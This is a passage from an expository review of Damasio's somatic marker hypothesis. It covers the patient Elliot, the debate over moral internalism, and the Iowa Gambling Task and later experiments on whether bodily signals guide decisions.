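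They think the evidence suggests a problem at the beginning or end of the decision process. Elliot did well when Saver asked him for options, consequences and moral judgements, so they infer that the middle stages were intact. His problem would then be noticing that he needed to decide, or acting on his decision. The 1985 report gives some support for this, describing Elliot as "not spontaneously motivated for action" and saying it was as if he "forgot to remember" his goals. Perhaps he did choose a restaurant, failed to get out of the car, and started again.

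This argument works well for the stage of thinking of options but poorly for ranking them, because deciding what a stranger should do about a stolen drug is quite different from deciding where to have dinner tonight. Linquist and Bartol also claim that impulsive behaviour does not fit a fault in the middle stages, but someone who gave too little weight to distant losses when ranking options would look impulsive too. Linquist and Bartol acknowledge that the argument rests mainly on one patient, and they knew of no one who had repeated Saver's tasks.

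### Was the loss of emotion the cause?

Elliot had a high IQ, knew the rules of social life and could foresee consequences, but he still ruined himself. One well-tested patient is enough to show that these abilities do not guarantee practical intelligence.

It is much harder to show that Elliot made bad decisions because he had lost emotion. Damasio found both flat emotion and poor decision-making in all twelve patients he had studied with damage like Elliot's, but the two would also occur together if the damaged region supported each separately. Damasio strongly suspects a causal link. He suggests that Elliot's lack of feeling stopped him from giving different values to different options, which left his "decision-making landscape hopelessly flat". He also suggests that it may have made Elliot's thoughts too unstable to hold in mind while he chose.

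The damage affects other abilities that people need for good decisions. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) tested people's ability to read emotion from non-verbal signals. The 20 patients with ventromedial damage did worse than 23 healthy volunteers, while 9 patients with damage higher up and further out on the frontal lobes did not. Someone who misreads people might trust a dishonest partner even if his own feelings were normal. The paper lists other proposed explanations, including an inability to adjust when rewards change and difficulty understanding what other people are thinking. Elliot's cartoon and card-sorting results count somewhat against these explanations in his case, though both tasks were much simpler than running a business.

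Comparisons between patients can also mislead, because the effect of losing brain tissue depends on what that tissue was doing before. Loring and Meador describe K.M., who had violent moods and severe epilepsy after a head injury at 16. The surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of his frontal lobes. K.M. became considerate and popular, his IQ score rose from 83 to 94, and he later served in the army. He probably improved because the epileptic tissue that Penfield removed had been disrupting the rest of his brain.

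Elliot also had 35 years of ordinary emotional life before his operation. Loring and Meador contrast him with two people who suffered frontal damage before they were 16 months old. As adults they stole, lied and attacked people. Unlike Elliot, they could not state the social rules when researchers asked, presumably because they had never learned them. Elliot's ability to answer may therefore depend on emotions he had earlier in life. His case shows that someone can keep social knowledge after losing much of their feeling, but not that they could acquire it without feeling. The two early cases are too few to show that learning it requires emotion, particularly as only one involved damage to the ventromedial region on both sides.

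### Elliot still wanted things

Elliot still cared about some things. He took up new pastimes and started several businesses. After his second divorce, he considered marrying a socialite 14 years older than him and tried to persuade her to back a luxury travel company that would drive wealthy people around the country in a motor home.

Elliot was slow to start the day, but unlike some patients, he had not lost all initiative. He had passions in Hume's broad sense and desires in Michael Smith's. Because he still had motivation, his failure can't show that practical intelligence needs a motivational system. If he felt as little as Damasio believed, his case suggests that desires can keep motivating a person after most feeling has gone.

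However, he failed to put more important goals ahead of less important ones. An interesting document could distract him from sorting the papers, even though he needed to finish to keep his job. Loss of feeling may explain this, but a fault in ranking goals or keeping them in mind would produce much the same behavior.

### Roskies on moral judgement without motivation

Elliot's answers to moral questions are also relevant to the dispute between Hume's followers and his critics. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* describes strong motivational internalism, the view that anyone who makes a moral judgement must have some motivation to act on it. Someone who thinks lying is wrong might still lie because another motive is stronger, but must be at least slightly motivated not to. Pigden's Martian mantis, who knows that eating his brain would be wrong and doesn't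 care, would refute this view if she could exist.

Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, argues that patients with vmPFC damage are "walking counterexamples" to internalism, the view that moral judgements are intrinsically motivating. On her account, these patients have normal moral beliefs and make moral judgements, but they are not inclined to act on them. Internalists could weaken their view, for instance by saying that moral judgements motivate only people whose minds are working properly. But she argues that any version weak enough to fit the evidence is too weak to be philosophically interesting.

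Michael Cholbi replied that the patients have no moral beliefs. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answers that Cholbi cannot explain the patients' behaviour without crediting them with such beliefs. Elliot's recorded answers support Roskies. When Eslinger and Damasio asked him about a psychiatrist who refused to treat a man who had killed and eaten a fellow castaway, Elliot said the psychiatrist was wrong, because his duty was to treat patients and not to judge them. Elliot seems to have understood the question. The patients' moral judgement may not be entirely normal, though, since Koenigs, Young and colleagues, in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, found an unusual pattern of answers to some dilemmas.

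*Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017) disputes Roskies's reading of the neuropsychological evidence. That reading is open to objection. Internalists say only that a moral judgement brings *some* motivation, and a patient who fails to act may have had a little. Elliot's moral tests were also hypothetical. Eslinger and Damasio asked about his own conduct, for example whether he would steal if he needed cash and was almost certain not to be caught. But he only had to answer, so the tests did not show what he did in real life when he judged that he ought to do something. Most of his known failures were also imprudent, not immoral. He lost his own savings and jobs, and his manners remained appropriate.

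If Roskies is right about the patients, their cases support Hume's claim that a belief about what is right does not move anyone by itself. But the patients plan too badly for themselves to show that a competent planner can be indifferent to morality. They seem to have lost both good planning and responsiveness to moral reasons, but this does not show that one depends on the other, because the same brain damage caused both losses.

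## The Iowa Gambling Task experiments

Elliot's bad decisions ruined his life, but he passed nearly every test his doctors gave him, so nobody could study those decisions as he made them. Damasio's group at the University of Iowa solved this problem with a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task, which Elliot played badly every time. The group could also measure small changes in players' sweating before each choice, to look for the emotional signal that, according to Damasio's theory, Elliot lacked.

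### The four decks

In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues gave each player $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards that looked the same. Players turned over one card at a time, from any deck, and tried to make as much profit as they could. Every card won them money, and some also carried a penalty. Players learned both amounts only after turning the card over. Nobody told them that the game would stop after 100 cards.

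| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in ten cards | Total penalty | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay more per card but lose money in the long run. The average result of a card is the win, minus the chance of a penalty multiplied by the penalty's average size:

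- Deck A: 100 − (5/10 × 250) = −25
- Deck B: 100 − (1/10 × 1,250) = −25
- Deck C: 50 − (5/10 × 50) = +25
- Deck D: 50 − (1/10 × 250) = +25

On these averages, a player who chose at random would roughly break even, while one who took all 100 cards from decks A and B would lose about $2,500, which is more than the loan.

The researchers did not want players to be able to calculate the net result of each deck exactly, because people can rarely calculate how a job or a friendship will turn out. Some healthy people with high IQs and excellent memories, whom the researchers asked to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, could not give these net results. However, a player can do well without exact figures by noticing that a deck takes back more than it pays.

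### How the patients played

The 44 healthy people began by favouring decks A and B, probably because these pay more, and then moved to C and D, going back to A and B only occasionally. Elliot and six patients with similar damage also tried all the decks but kept going back to A and B. Elliot played again a month later, the day after that, and six months later, and did no better, whereas healthy people improved with practice.

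Nine people with damage to other parts of the brain played as well as the healthy group, although several had poor memories. Brain damage in general therefore doesn't explain why the vmPFC patients lost. But the researchers chose patients who had both vmPFC damage and a record of bad decisions. Anyone with the same damage who was managing life well would not have been in the sample, so the experiment can't show how often the damage has this effect.

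Bechara and colleagues considered whether the patients were too drawn to winning or did not mind losing. They built a version of the game in which the penalties came first and the rewards later. The immediate penalties influenced the patients more than the delayed rewards did, which fits neither explanation. The researchers concluded that the patients had a kind of "myopia" and responded only to immediate prospects, good or bad. Dunn and colleagues describe a 2000 follow-up in which patients did worse than healthy people at this reversed game and at a version where the bad decks were even worse than in the original.

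The 1994 paper offered two explanations for the myopia. Patients might be able to imagine a future loss but not keep it in mind long enough to reason about it. Or they might keep it in mind but have nothing to mark it as bad, as the somatic marker hypothesis predicts. The group looked for evidence of these markers in the players' skin responses.

### Sweating before a choice

In *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996), the Iowa group recorded skin conductance during the game in 12 healthy people and 7 patients with prefrontal damage. Both groups' skin reacted after wins and losses. As the game went on, the healthy players' skin also began to react in the few seconds before they chose, and more strongly before they chose from a bad deck. The patients never developed this anticipatory response.

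Until then, the group had mainly shown that the same patients had both flat emotions and poor judgement. It now had a bodily signal that came before the choice and was missing in people who chose badly. But it was still unclear whether the signal came before or after players suspected the bad decks. A player who already suspects deck B may sweat because of the suspicion, and the sweating then need not influence the choice.

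In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the Iowa group tried to establish which came first. Ten healthy people and six patients played the game. An experimenter interrupted them after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. From the answers, the researchers divided the game into four periods:

- **Before any penalty.** The player has only won money.
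- **Before a hunch.** From about the 10th card, the player has met penalties but can't say which decks are good or bad.
- **Hunch.** From about the 50th card, the player has some idea which decks are good or bad.
- **Understanding.** From about the 80th card, the player is confident about the decks.

The Iowa group reported that healthy players began to sweat when about to choose from a bad deck, and began to prefer the good decks, before they had a hunch about which were better. About 30 per cent of these players never reached the last period, in which players could explain which decks were better, but they still played normally. Half the patients did reach it and went on choosing badly. The group concluded that people can choose well without knowing why, and that knowing which choice is better does not always lead them to make it.

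These percentages come from very few people. Half the patients is three people, and much of the evidence that knowledge is not enough comes from them. Their behaviour does resemble that of Elliot, who could also say what would probably happen and then ignore it.

### What the players knew

In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) questioned whether the 1997 experiment showed, as many readers thought, that the body learns which decks are bad before the mind does. They suspected that the experimenters' questions were too vague. The experimenters had said "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game", and players might not have mentioned an idea they were still unsure of.

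The researchers repeated the experiment with 40 students, 20 of whom answered the original questions. The other 20 answered much more specific questions at the same points in the game. These students rated each deck and said which they would choose if they could use only one from then on. They also estimated what each deck paid, how often it carried a penalty, and how large the penalties were. From those three estimates, the researchers could calculate what each student should have expected from each deck, using the formula above.

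Maia and McClelland also changed what counted as a good choice. The cards come in a fixed order, and decks A and B give the best results early in the game, so a student who prefers deck B at that stage is responding sensibly to the evidence. Maia and McClelland therefore counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had given that student the best average result so far.

As early as the 20th card, most of the students who got the specific questions could identify one of their two best decks. They were more reliable at identifying the best decks than at choosing them. When students chose well, they could nearly always give figures that justified the choice. One of the few exceptions seemed to be playing at random. Another gave figures that pointed to the wrong decks, but her more general remarks were enough to explain her choices.

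The specific questions might have taught the students how to think about the game, but the two groups played about equally well. The students who answered the original questions also reproduced the statistically significant findings from 1997. The 1997 study had also claimed that people chose well before they had even a hunch, but its data for that claim were not statistically significant.

Maia and McClelland acknowledge that being able to report a fact when asked doesn't prove that the fact guided the choice, and they don't rule out unconscious influences. They claim only that unconscious markers aren't needed to explain how the students played. To test for such influences, they suggest giving players a second task that occupies working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. If unconscious signals were guiding their choices, the second task might hardly affect their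 play.

The game also makes conscious reasoning fairly easy. Players can take as long as they like, the results are in plain numbers, and each deck always pays the same amount. When researchers measure skin conductance, they typically leave more than 15 seconds between cards so that it can settle, which gives players even more time to think.

### The Iowa group's reply

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that their theory concerns emotion rather than consciousness, so a somatic marker could help even someone who knows exactly which decks are bad. They also pointed out that the new experiment included no patients or skin measurements. They welcomed the finding that the students' knowledge of the decks was better than their choices, because it suggests that good decisions require something besides knowledge.

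Dunn and colleagues see this as a retreat, since the group had earlier stressed that unconscious biases guide people before conscious knowledge does. That is a little harsh, because *Descartes' Error* had already allowed for conscious markers. But the reply gives up much of the value of the 1997 experiment, which was supposed to show that the signal came before the knowledge. If players already know something about the decks, that knowledge may be causing their sweating. And the students whose choices were worse than their knowledge of the decks may just have been exploring the other decks, as Maia and McClelland suggest.

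The reply is more persuasive about the patients. Bechara and colleagues ask why patients who understood the decks still showed no anticipatory sweating, if the sweating merely comes from understanding them. Maia and McClelland had already suggested an answer. In healthy people, knowledge of the decks might produce both the sweating and the good choices, and vmPFC damage might disconnect that knowledge from both. The lack of sweating would then be a second symptom of the damage rather than the cause of the poor choices, as Elliot's flat emotions may have been.

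The evidence from these patients fits both accounts equally well. To decide between them, researchers would have to change the bodily signal without damaging the vmPFC, or find people who learn the game without the signal.

### What the skin response tracks

Decks A and B lose money on average, but they also have larger wins and penalties. Players might be sweating because the decks are bad or because the stakes are high. Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tomb and colleagues (2002) separated these possibilities by giving the *good* decks the larger wins and penalties. Players still preferred the good decks, but now they sweated more before choosing from them.

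Damasio's group offered two replies. A marker can be positive as well as negative, so players may have been sweating because the good decks attracted them. Or the sweat may have been a warning of a large penalty, and the players may have overruled that warning by conscious judgement.

Both replies are possible, but they weaken the original claim. If sweat can mean either "take this" or "avoid this", the player needs some other bodily signal to tell which it means. Maia and McClelland note that the Iowa group had not found any such signal. And if players consciously overruled the warning, then their conscious judgement led them to the good decks.

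This also matters for the distinction between affect and valuation. A signal that rises only with the size of the stakes can't be used to rank the decks, but it could make a player pay more attention to an important choice.

Crone and colleagues (2004) found that some people learned the game without the signal. They gave 96 students a modified version and divided them into good, moderate and poor performers. Only the good performers showed more sweating and a greater slowing of the heart before choosing from bad decks. The moderate performers learned to prefer the good decks without either response. Dunn and colleagues say this suggests that the markers are neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well. They add that the moderate group might have relied on an unmeasured signal, perhaps from the facial muscles, and that the modified game may have differed from the original in some important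 way.

Damasio could also appeal to the as-if loop, but this defence would weaken the evidence that the Iowa group's patients lacked markers. The group inferred this partly because the patients did not sweat before choosing. If healthy people can have markers without sweating, perhaps the patients can too.

Other experiments conflict on which skin responses matter. Suzuki and colleagues (2003) tested 40 Japanese students, who sweated more before choosing from the risky decks. But these responses were as large early in the game as later, as if the students had not learned them from experience. They also did not predict how often a student chose a risky deck. Students who reacted more strongly *after* seeing the result of a card tended to learn better. In an experiment by Crone and colleagues, however, reactions to results did not distinguish good players from bad ones.

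Amiez and colleagues (2003) tested rhesus monkeys on a simplified version of the game and found that the monkeys' skin responded after they had made a decision, while they were expecting the reward. A response that comes after a decision can't have influenced that decision, though it might affect the next one.

### Later studies of skin conductance

Xu and Huang (2020), in *Electrophysiological Measurement of Emotion and Somatic State Affecting Ambiguity Decision*, review the later research. They cite a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) in which healthy players with larger anticipatory responses overall tended to do better at the game, although the effect was small in most of the studies.

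In the theory, the response guides choices, so it should differ between good and bad decks. A larger response overall isn't enough, because a player who finds the game exciting may sweat more before every card and also concentrate harder. The meta-analysis found weaker evidence for a difference between decks, and many studies had not reported it. Xu and Huang suspect publication bias, the tendency for disappointing results to go unpublished.

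Even the direction of the effect varies. In a study of 30 healthy women, those with larger anticipatory responses won more money, but in a study of 445 people, those with larger responses did worse. Xu and Huang suggest this may be because about two-thirds of the people in the larger study were experts in economics and finance. If they are right, knowledge from outside the game can reverse the relation between sweating and success, which would be surprising if sweating caused the success.

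Two smaller studies in the review address the order of events more directly. In one, most of 32 postgraduate students knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards, and the researchers found no difference in sweating between good and bad decks before the students knew this much. The other had only eight healthy players, but they came to prefer the good decks long before they began to sweat more over the bad ones, which is the reverse of what the Iowa group had reported.

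Xu and Huang try to reconcile the findings by proposing that the signals play different roles at different stages. During roughly the first 30 cards, the player might learn unconsciously from reactions to results. That learning might then produce the anticipatory response, which would help the player form a hunch. Neither response would matter much once the player understood the decks. The proposal is reasonable to test, but it doesn't fit the eight players whose preference came first. It is also hard to reconcile with what most of Maia and McClelland's students already knew at card 20.

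### When a good deck turns bad

Maia and McClelland argue that patients with vmPFC damage may lose because they can't overcome the preference they learn at the beginning, an explanation that doesn't depend on sweating. Deck B gives a long run of $100 wins before its first penalty, a loss of $1,250, so players first learn to like the deck and then have to abandon it.

Psychologists call this ability *reversal learning*, and they can test it without a gambling game. Rolls and colleagues (1994) showed people one of two patterns at a time on a touch screen. Touching one won a point, and touching the other lost one. Once the person had learned which pattern to touch, the researchers reversed the rule. Patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes could often report that the rule had changed, but did not change their behaviour to match. The patients who had the most trouble with this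 task also had the most trouble in daily life.

The Iowa group objected that these patients' damage extended further to the side than its own patients' damage did. Fellows and Farah (2003) then tested patients whose damage was confined to the vmPFC. They learned the original rule normally but had difficulty when it changed.

In their next study, published in 2005, Fellows and Farah reordered the cards in the gambling game. Each deck kept its usual payoffs, but decks A and B no longer looked good at the start. Maia and McClelland report that, overall, patients with vmPFC damage now played as well as healthy people.

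This is the most damaging result for the Iowa group's account. The reordered game still has uncertain rewards and penalties, and players still have to give up large wins for a better long-run result. If the patients had no emotional signal to warn them off decks A and B, they should have failed at this version too. Studies of this kind usually have few patients, so a finding of "no difference" needs repeating before anyone relies on it heavily.

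The result also counts against the idea that the patients are short-sighted. Maia and McClelland point out that when a card carries a penalty, the player pays it at once. Someone who cared only about the next card could therefore play well, provided he could estimate how likely it was to cost him money. On this view, the patients have trouble revising those estimates or acting on the revised ones.

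### Is a signal to stop an emotion?

Bechara and colleagues accept that some patients have trouble with reversal learning, but argue that their theory explains this too. A player needs a signal to stop choosing a deck that used to pay. They think this signal is emotional, and therefore a somatic marker. They add that the brain regions involved in reversal learning are the same ones that process emotion.

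This could be true, but it needs separate evidence. A simple learning program can lower its estimate of a deck's value after a loss, and the lower estimate is enough to make it stop choosing that deck. If we define the same kind of change in a brain as emotional, we again reduce emotion to valuation. The overlap between brain regions is also weak evidence, since one region can have several functions.

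They also point out that many of these patients, like Elliot, cope very well with the rule changes in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, so they can't have a general inability to change course. But in that test the examiner says after every card whether the patient sorted it correctly, whereas in deck B losses usually come on only one card in ten. A patient might therefore cope with the sorting test's rule changes but fail to adjust to deck B's infrequent losses.

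The Iowa group also noticed that patients leave a bad deck after a large loss, much as healthy people do, but go back to it sooner. Stout and colleagues compared the patients' choices with a mathematical model of the game and concluded that the patients relied on the most recent result rather than the whole record. Such a patient would avoid deck B just after losing $1,250, but forget the loss after a few wins elsewhere.

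Giving too much weight to recent results is a plausible description of how the patients play, but it does not fit the reordered game well. Penalties in deck B would still be rare there, so a player who attended only to the latest result should keep returning to that deck. More importantly, giving too much weight to recent results is a fault in learning or memory, and loss of emotion is only one of many things that might cause it.

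### Healthy people who like deck B

The usual score for the game is the number of cards from C and D minus the number from A and B. This treats the two bad decks alike, and both lose an average of $25 a card, but many healthy players treat them very differently. Xu and Huang describe a series of studies by Chiu and colleagues in which healthy players kept choosing deck B even though it was losing them money, apparently because it rarely carried a penalty. Dunn and colleagues cite other studies, including those of Wilder and colleagues (1998) and Shurman and colleagues (2005), in which players' choices also varied with how often a deck carried a penalty.

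Healthy players' preference for deck B makes the patients' scores harder to interpret, because a patient who often chooses it may be showing an ordinary human preference in a stronger form. This preference is also a problem for what Colombetti calls the specific hypothesis, that markers anticipate long-term results. Healthy players presumably have working markers, and if these anticipated long-term results well, they should steer players away from deck B as firmly as from deck A.

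Education also affects scores. Evans and colleagues (2004) found that women without a university education improved twice as much over the last 40 cards as women with one. This difference is more likely to come from the strategies the women used than from university damaging their emotions, but a score alone isn't enough to identify a person's strategy.

### What a bad score can and cannot show

The finding that the patients do poorly at the original game is fairly secure. By 2005, the Iowa group had tested more than 80 healthy people with similar results, and most other laboratories that used the game had found much the same pattern of play. Using real money instead of play money doesn't seem to change the results. Groups known for poor decisions, such as compulsive gamblers, also do poorly at the game.

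People can fail at the game for many reasons. The Iowa group had given it to 45 patients with various kinds of frontal damage and 35 with damage further back or to the side. According to Dunn and colleagues, only those with damage to regions in Damasio's theory, such as the vmPFC and the amygdala, seemed to do badly. But Manes and colleagues (2002), and then Fellows and Farah, found that patients with damage higher up and further out on the frontal lobes also did badly. Bechara and colleagues agree, and explain that these patients have poor working memory. They think patients with vmPFC damage fail for a different reason, but you can't tell from a low score alone which problem a patient has.

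The experiments do support the claim that people with vmPFC damage have trouble either learning what a mix of wins and losses is worth or acting on what they have learned. This can happen even when they can say which decks are bad.

The experiments do not show that losing emotion causes the patients' poor performance. The anticipatory response is the experiments' only direct evidence of emotion, and some healthy people learn the game without it. A better test would weaken the signals between the body and the brain while leaving the vmPFC intact. Some patients with spinal injuries or nerve disorders nearly meet this condition.

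## Tests of whether signals from the body are needed

Skin measurements alone can't show that bodily signals improve people's choices. The largest responses come just before players take cards from the bad decks, which Dunn and colleagues point out could also mean that strong signals make people choose badly. Several research groups have therefore studied people whose bodily signals are weaker or stronger than usual.

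Signals from the body reach the brain by several routes. The spinal cord carries many of them, and the vagus nerve carries others from the heart and gut. The facial muscles have their own nerves, hormones travel in the blood, and the brain may respond to changes in its own temperature and chemistry. The patients in these studies had lost some of these routes, but none had lost all of them.

### Patients with weaker signals

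The first result favoured Damasio's hypothesis. In 1998 his group gave the Iowa Gambling Task to 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, a kind of nerve damage that reduces signals from the body to the brain. They played slightly worse than healthy people. When Dunn and colleagues reviewed the evidence, the group had published this result only in conference abstracts, without peer review, so other researchers could not check how the group had chosen the patients or whether the patients had other problems that might affect their play.

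Pure autonomic failure provides a more direct test. In this rare disease, the nerves that control automatic functions such as heart rate, blood pressure and sweating degenerate, often from middle age. Patients' bodies therefore cannot produce many of the reactions that Damasio's theory relies on. Heims and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, tested people with the disease on the gambling task and described them as "unimpaired". Dunn and colleagues report that the six patients chose from the good decks significantly more often than the comparison group. A study of six people can easily miss a real weakness, but that would not explain why the patients did better than the comparison group.

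The patients also did as well as healthy people at recognising facial expressions and working out what others were thinking. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions. Heims and colleagues think this test may depend more on a person's own feelings, and say the finding needs confirmation.

Some people with the disease also manage in ordinary life. *Relationships Between Cardiovascular Autonomic Profile and Work Ability* describes 11 patients, with an average age of 57, who still had jobs. The researchers recruited only people in work, so the study can't show how many patients stop working. But it does show that the fading of the body's automatic reactions doesn't always lead to a working life like Elliot's.

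North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, tested people with complete tetraplegia from an injury at the sixth neck vertebra. Based on Damasio's theory, they expected these patients to take more risks than comparable healthy people. They found no significant difference between the two groups in the cards they chose or the money they ended up with.

This result is harder to interpret because spinal cord injuries only partly disrupt the connection between emotion and bodily arousal, according to *Emotional and autonomic consequences of spinal cord injury* (Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues, 2005). Studies also disagree about whether the injuries make emotions less intense. Dunn and colleagues cite three that found this effect and a more recent one that did not.

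Naccache and colleagues (2005) studied a patient with the opposite combination. RMB, who had damage to the inner surface of the left frontal lobe, reported normal feelings about emotional pictures and had normal bodily reactions to them, but still played the gambling task badly. Dunn and colleagues conclude that emotional signals are neither necessary nor sufficient for playing well. RMB's case supports only the claim that they aren't sufficient, because a person who fails with emotion can't show that others would succeed without it. Reacting normally to a picture is also different from having a warning signal before choosing a card.

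### Stimulating the vagus nerve

Researchers can also add a signal, rather than study people who have lost one. Some people with epilepsy have an implanted device that stimulates the vagus nerve to reduce their seizures. In *The Effects of Vagus Nerve Stimulation on Decision-Making* (2004), Martin, Denburg and colleagues asked eight such patients to play the gambling task twice, once with weak stimulation and once without. The patients did not know when the device was on, and the researchers varied which condition came first.

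Martin and colleagues report that the patients made better choices with stimulation, but call the result preliminary. Dunn and colleagues note that the two conditions did not differ over the whole game. With stimulation, the patients began with the bad decks and moved to the good ones, as healthy players do, while without it they began with the good decks and drifted away from them. Part of the apparent benefit therefore comes from the unstimulated patients getting worse as they played, which is hard to explain.

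Even a clear benefit from the stimulation would not show that the patients were using somatic markers, because stimulation that doesn't depend on which deck a player is considering can't mark one deck as worse than another. Any benefit may come from improved attention or memory.

Two later studies have the same problem. They suggest that the vagus nerve can influence choices, but neither shows that it signals to the brain which option is better. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Vagus Nerve Stimulation Alters Phase Synchrony of the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, reported that stimulation improved rats' decisions in a gambling task designed for rats. Steenbergen, Colzato and Maraver (2019), in *Vagal signaling and the somatic marker hypothesis*, stimulated the nerve through the skin and measured delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. The effect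 depended on how positive the person's mood was.

### Sensing one's own heartbeat

People differ in how accurately they sense signals from their bodies. If those signals guide decisions, people who sense them more accurately might make better choices. In the most common test of this ability, people silently count their heartbeats for short periods without taking their pulse, and the experimenter compares their count with a recording.

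The largest of these studies, *Interoceptive accuracy is associated with benefits in decision making in children* (Pollatos, Mönkemöller and colleagues, 2023), tested 1,454 children aged 6 to 11 twice, about a year apart. As expected, children who scored higher on heartbeat perception made better choices in the gambling task. A brain-imaging study, *Interoceptive awareness moderates neural activity during decision-making*, found that in people who perceived their heartbeats accurately, activity in the right anterior insula was related to how well they played. The insula is one of the brain regions that represent the state of the body.

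These are correlations. A child who concentrates well might do better at both counting and cards. *Heart Rate Variability and Decision-Making* found that good players had more of the variation in resting heart rate that the vagus nerve controls. But the paper interprets this variation as a sign that inhibitory circuits in the brain are working well. If so, good self-control could explain both the heart rate and the choices, without any signal from the heart guiding the player.

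The counting test also has a serious flaw, because people can score well without feeling their heartbeats. Researchers usually score it as 1 minus the error divided by the true number of beats. Suppose someone's heart beats 54 times in 45 seconds. If she feels no heartbeats and counts the seconds instead, she will answer 45 and score 1 − 9/54, or about 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

*Interoceptive grounding of conceptual knowledge* lists other influences on people's answers, including body fat, blood pressure and beliefs about their own heart rate. Its researchers therefore told people to report only beats they really felt. In *Validity Concerns About the Heartbeat Counting Task Extend to Alcohol Use disorder*, the average score was 0.57 on the usual version of the test but 0.31 on an adapted one. People with more education tended to score higher, although there is no obvious reason education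 would help people feel their heartbeat.

In another test, people hear tones and judge whether they coincide with their own heartbeats. Adams, Palmer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments* that the two-choice version of this test is also a poor measure of how accurately people sense their heartbeats. Until researchers have a better measure, a link between heartbeat scores and good decisions is weak evidence that people decide by sensing their bodies.

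Even if the scores are accurate, sensing the heart may affect how people feel about a choice more than what they choose. *Interoceptive Accuracy Did Not Affect Moral Decision-Making* found that people's scores did not affect their decisions in moral dilemmas but did affect how much they regretted those decisions.

### Can any patient refute the theory?

Defenders of the theory can argue that each group of patients still had the signals it needed. North and O'Carroll suggest that the vagus nerve, other nerves in the head, and hormones may matter at least as much as the spinal cord. Heims and colleagues note that patients with autonomic failure still receive signals from their muscles. These patients also fell ill late in life, so they may rely on established habits and the "as-if loop", in which the brain simulates a bodily reaction.

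Each defence is plausible by itself. Together, they imply that the brain can do without most of the spinal signals if it has the autonomic ones, and without the autonomic ones if it has signals from the muscles. The theory could be true in this form, but then no single route would be necessary. The appeal to habit is less convincing, because the gambling task requires new learning. The four decks look identical, and a player can't work out from decades of sensible behaviour which ones lose money.

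The as-if loop, in which the brain simulates signals from the body, is the harder defence to test. Dunn and colleagues argue that researchers could hardly find someone who had lost both this ability and every route by which real signals reach the brain. Such a person's injuries would probably be so extensive that nobody could tell which of them had impaired the person's decisions.

The theory would be easier to test if it specified when the brain uses the body and when it uses the simulation. In 2004, Bechara proposed that the brain uses the body when outcomes are uncertain and the simulation when they are predictable. Outcomes in the gambling task are uncertain, so under this rule patients with autonomic failure should have done badly. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research on learning without awareness, instead describes the theory as holding that markers bypass the body more often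 than not, which is consistent with the patients' success.

There is also some evidence that autonomic failure affects the as-if loop. Critchley and colleagues (2003) scanned 15 patients and found less grey matter in the insula and the anterior cingulate, two regions that help represent and regulate the body. Dunn and colleagues say this makes the patients' good play especially hard for the theory to explain. That is a fair point, but a region that has lost some grey matter may still work well enough for a card game.

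Damasio's group has a similar explanation for healthy people who play badly. About a fifth of normal adults prefer the losing decks, and some of them sweat beforehand as good players do. Bechara and Damasio (2002) classified these people afterwards as risk-takers who override their markers. So the group can say that someone who plays badly lacks markers if he doesn't sweat and ignored them if he does. Someone who plays well without sweating might be using the as-if loop. Any of these explanations could be correct, but an experiment can test them only if researchers say in advance which one applies.

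Dunn and colleagues suggest scanning people with spinal injuries as they play to see whether activity in the as-if loop accounts for their success. Researchers could also test patients soon after an injury, before their brains have had time to adapt.

### A game in which less emotion paid

Damasio once described a patient with vmPFC damage who drove safely over an icy road. Other drivers panicked, braked and skidded, but he stayed calm and remembered that braking was a mistake. Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, including Damasio and Bechara, looked for the same advantage in a laboratory in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005).

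Each player received $20 and played 20 rounds. In each round, the player could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar, and tails returned $2.50. The expected value of a bet was therefore:

(1/2 × $0) + (1/2 × $2.50) = $1.25

On average, betting a dollar returned 25 cents more than keeping it. A player who always bet could expect to finish with $25. She would finish with less than $20 only if she won seven tosses or fewer, which has a probability of about 13 per cent.

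The researchers tested 15 patients with damage to regions involved in emotion, including the amygdala, the underside of the frontal lobes, and the insula and nearby areas that represent the body. They compared them with 19 healthy people and with 7 patients with damage higher up and further out on the frontal lobes. The last column of the table shows each group's expected earnings, given how often it bet, which are $20 plus 25 cents per bet.

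| Group | Rounds bet | Bet after a loss | Bet after a win | Average final amount | Expected from rate of betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to emotional circuits | 83.7% | 85.2% | 84.0% | $25.70 | $24.19 |
| Healthy people | 57.6% | 40.5% | 61.7% | $22.80 | $22.88 |
| Damage elsewhere | 60.7% | 37.1% | 75.0% | $20.07 | $23.04 |

Luck clearly affected the winnings, since the patients with damage elsewhere bet slightly more often than the healthy people but finished with less money. How often people bet is therefore the better measure, and on that measure the patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion still did much better than the others.

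All three groups began by betting often. The healthy people then became more cautious, especially after losing, although a lost toss does not change the odds of the next one. Shiv and colleagues think losing upset the healthy players and discouraged them from betting, while the patients were less affected. But the researchers inferred this from how people bet, and a healthy player might instead have stopped because he wrongly believed that a loss made another loss more likely.

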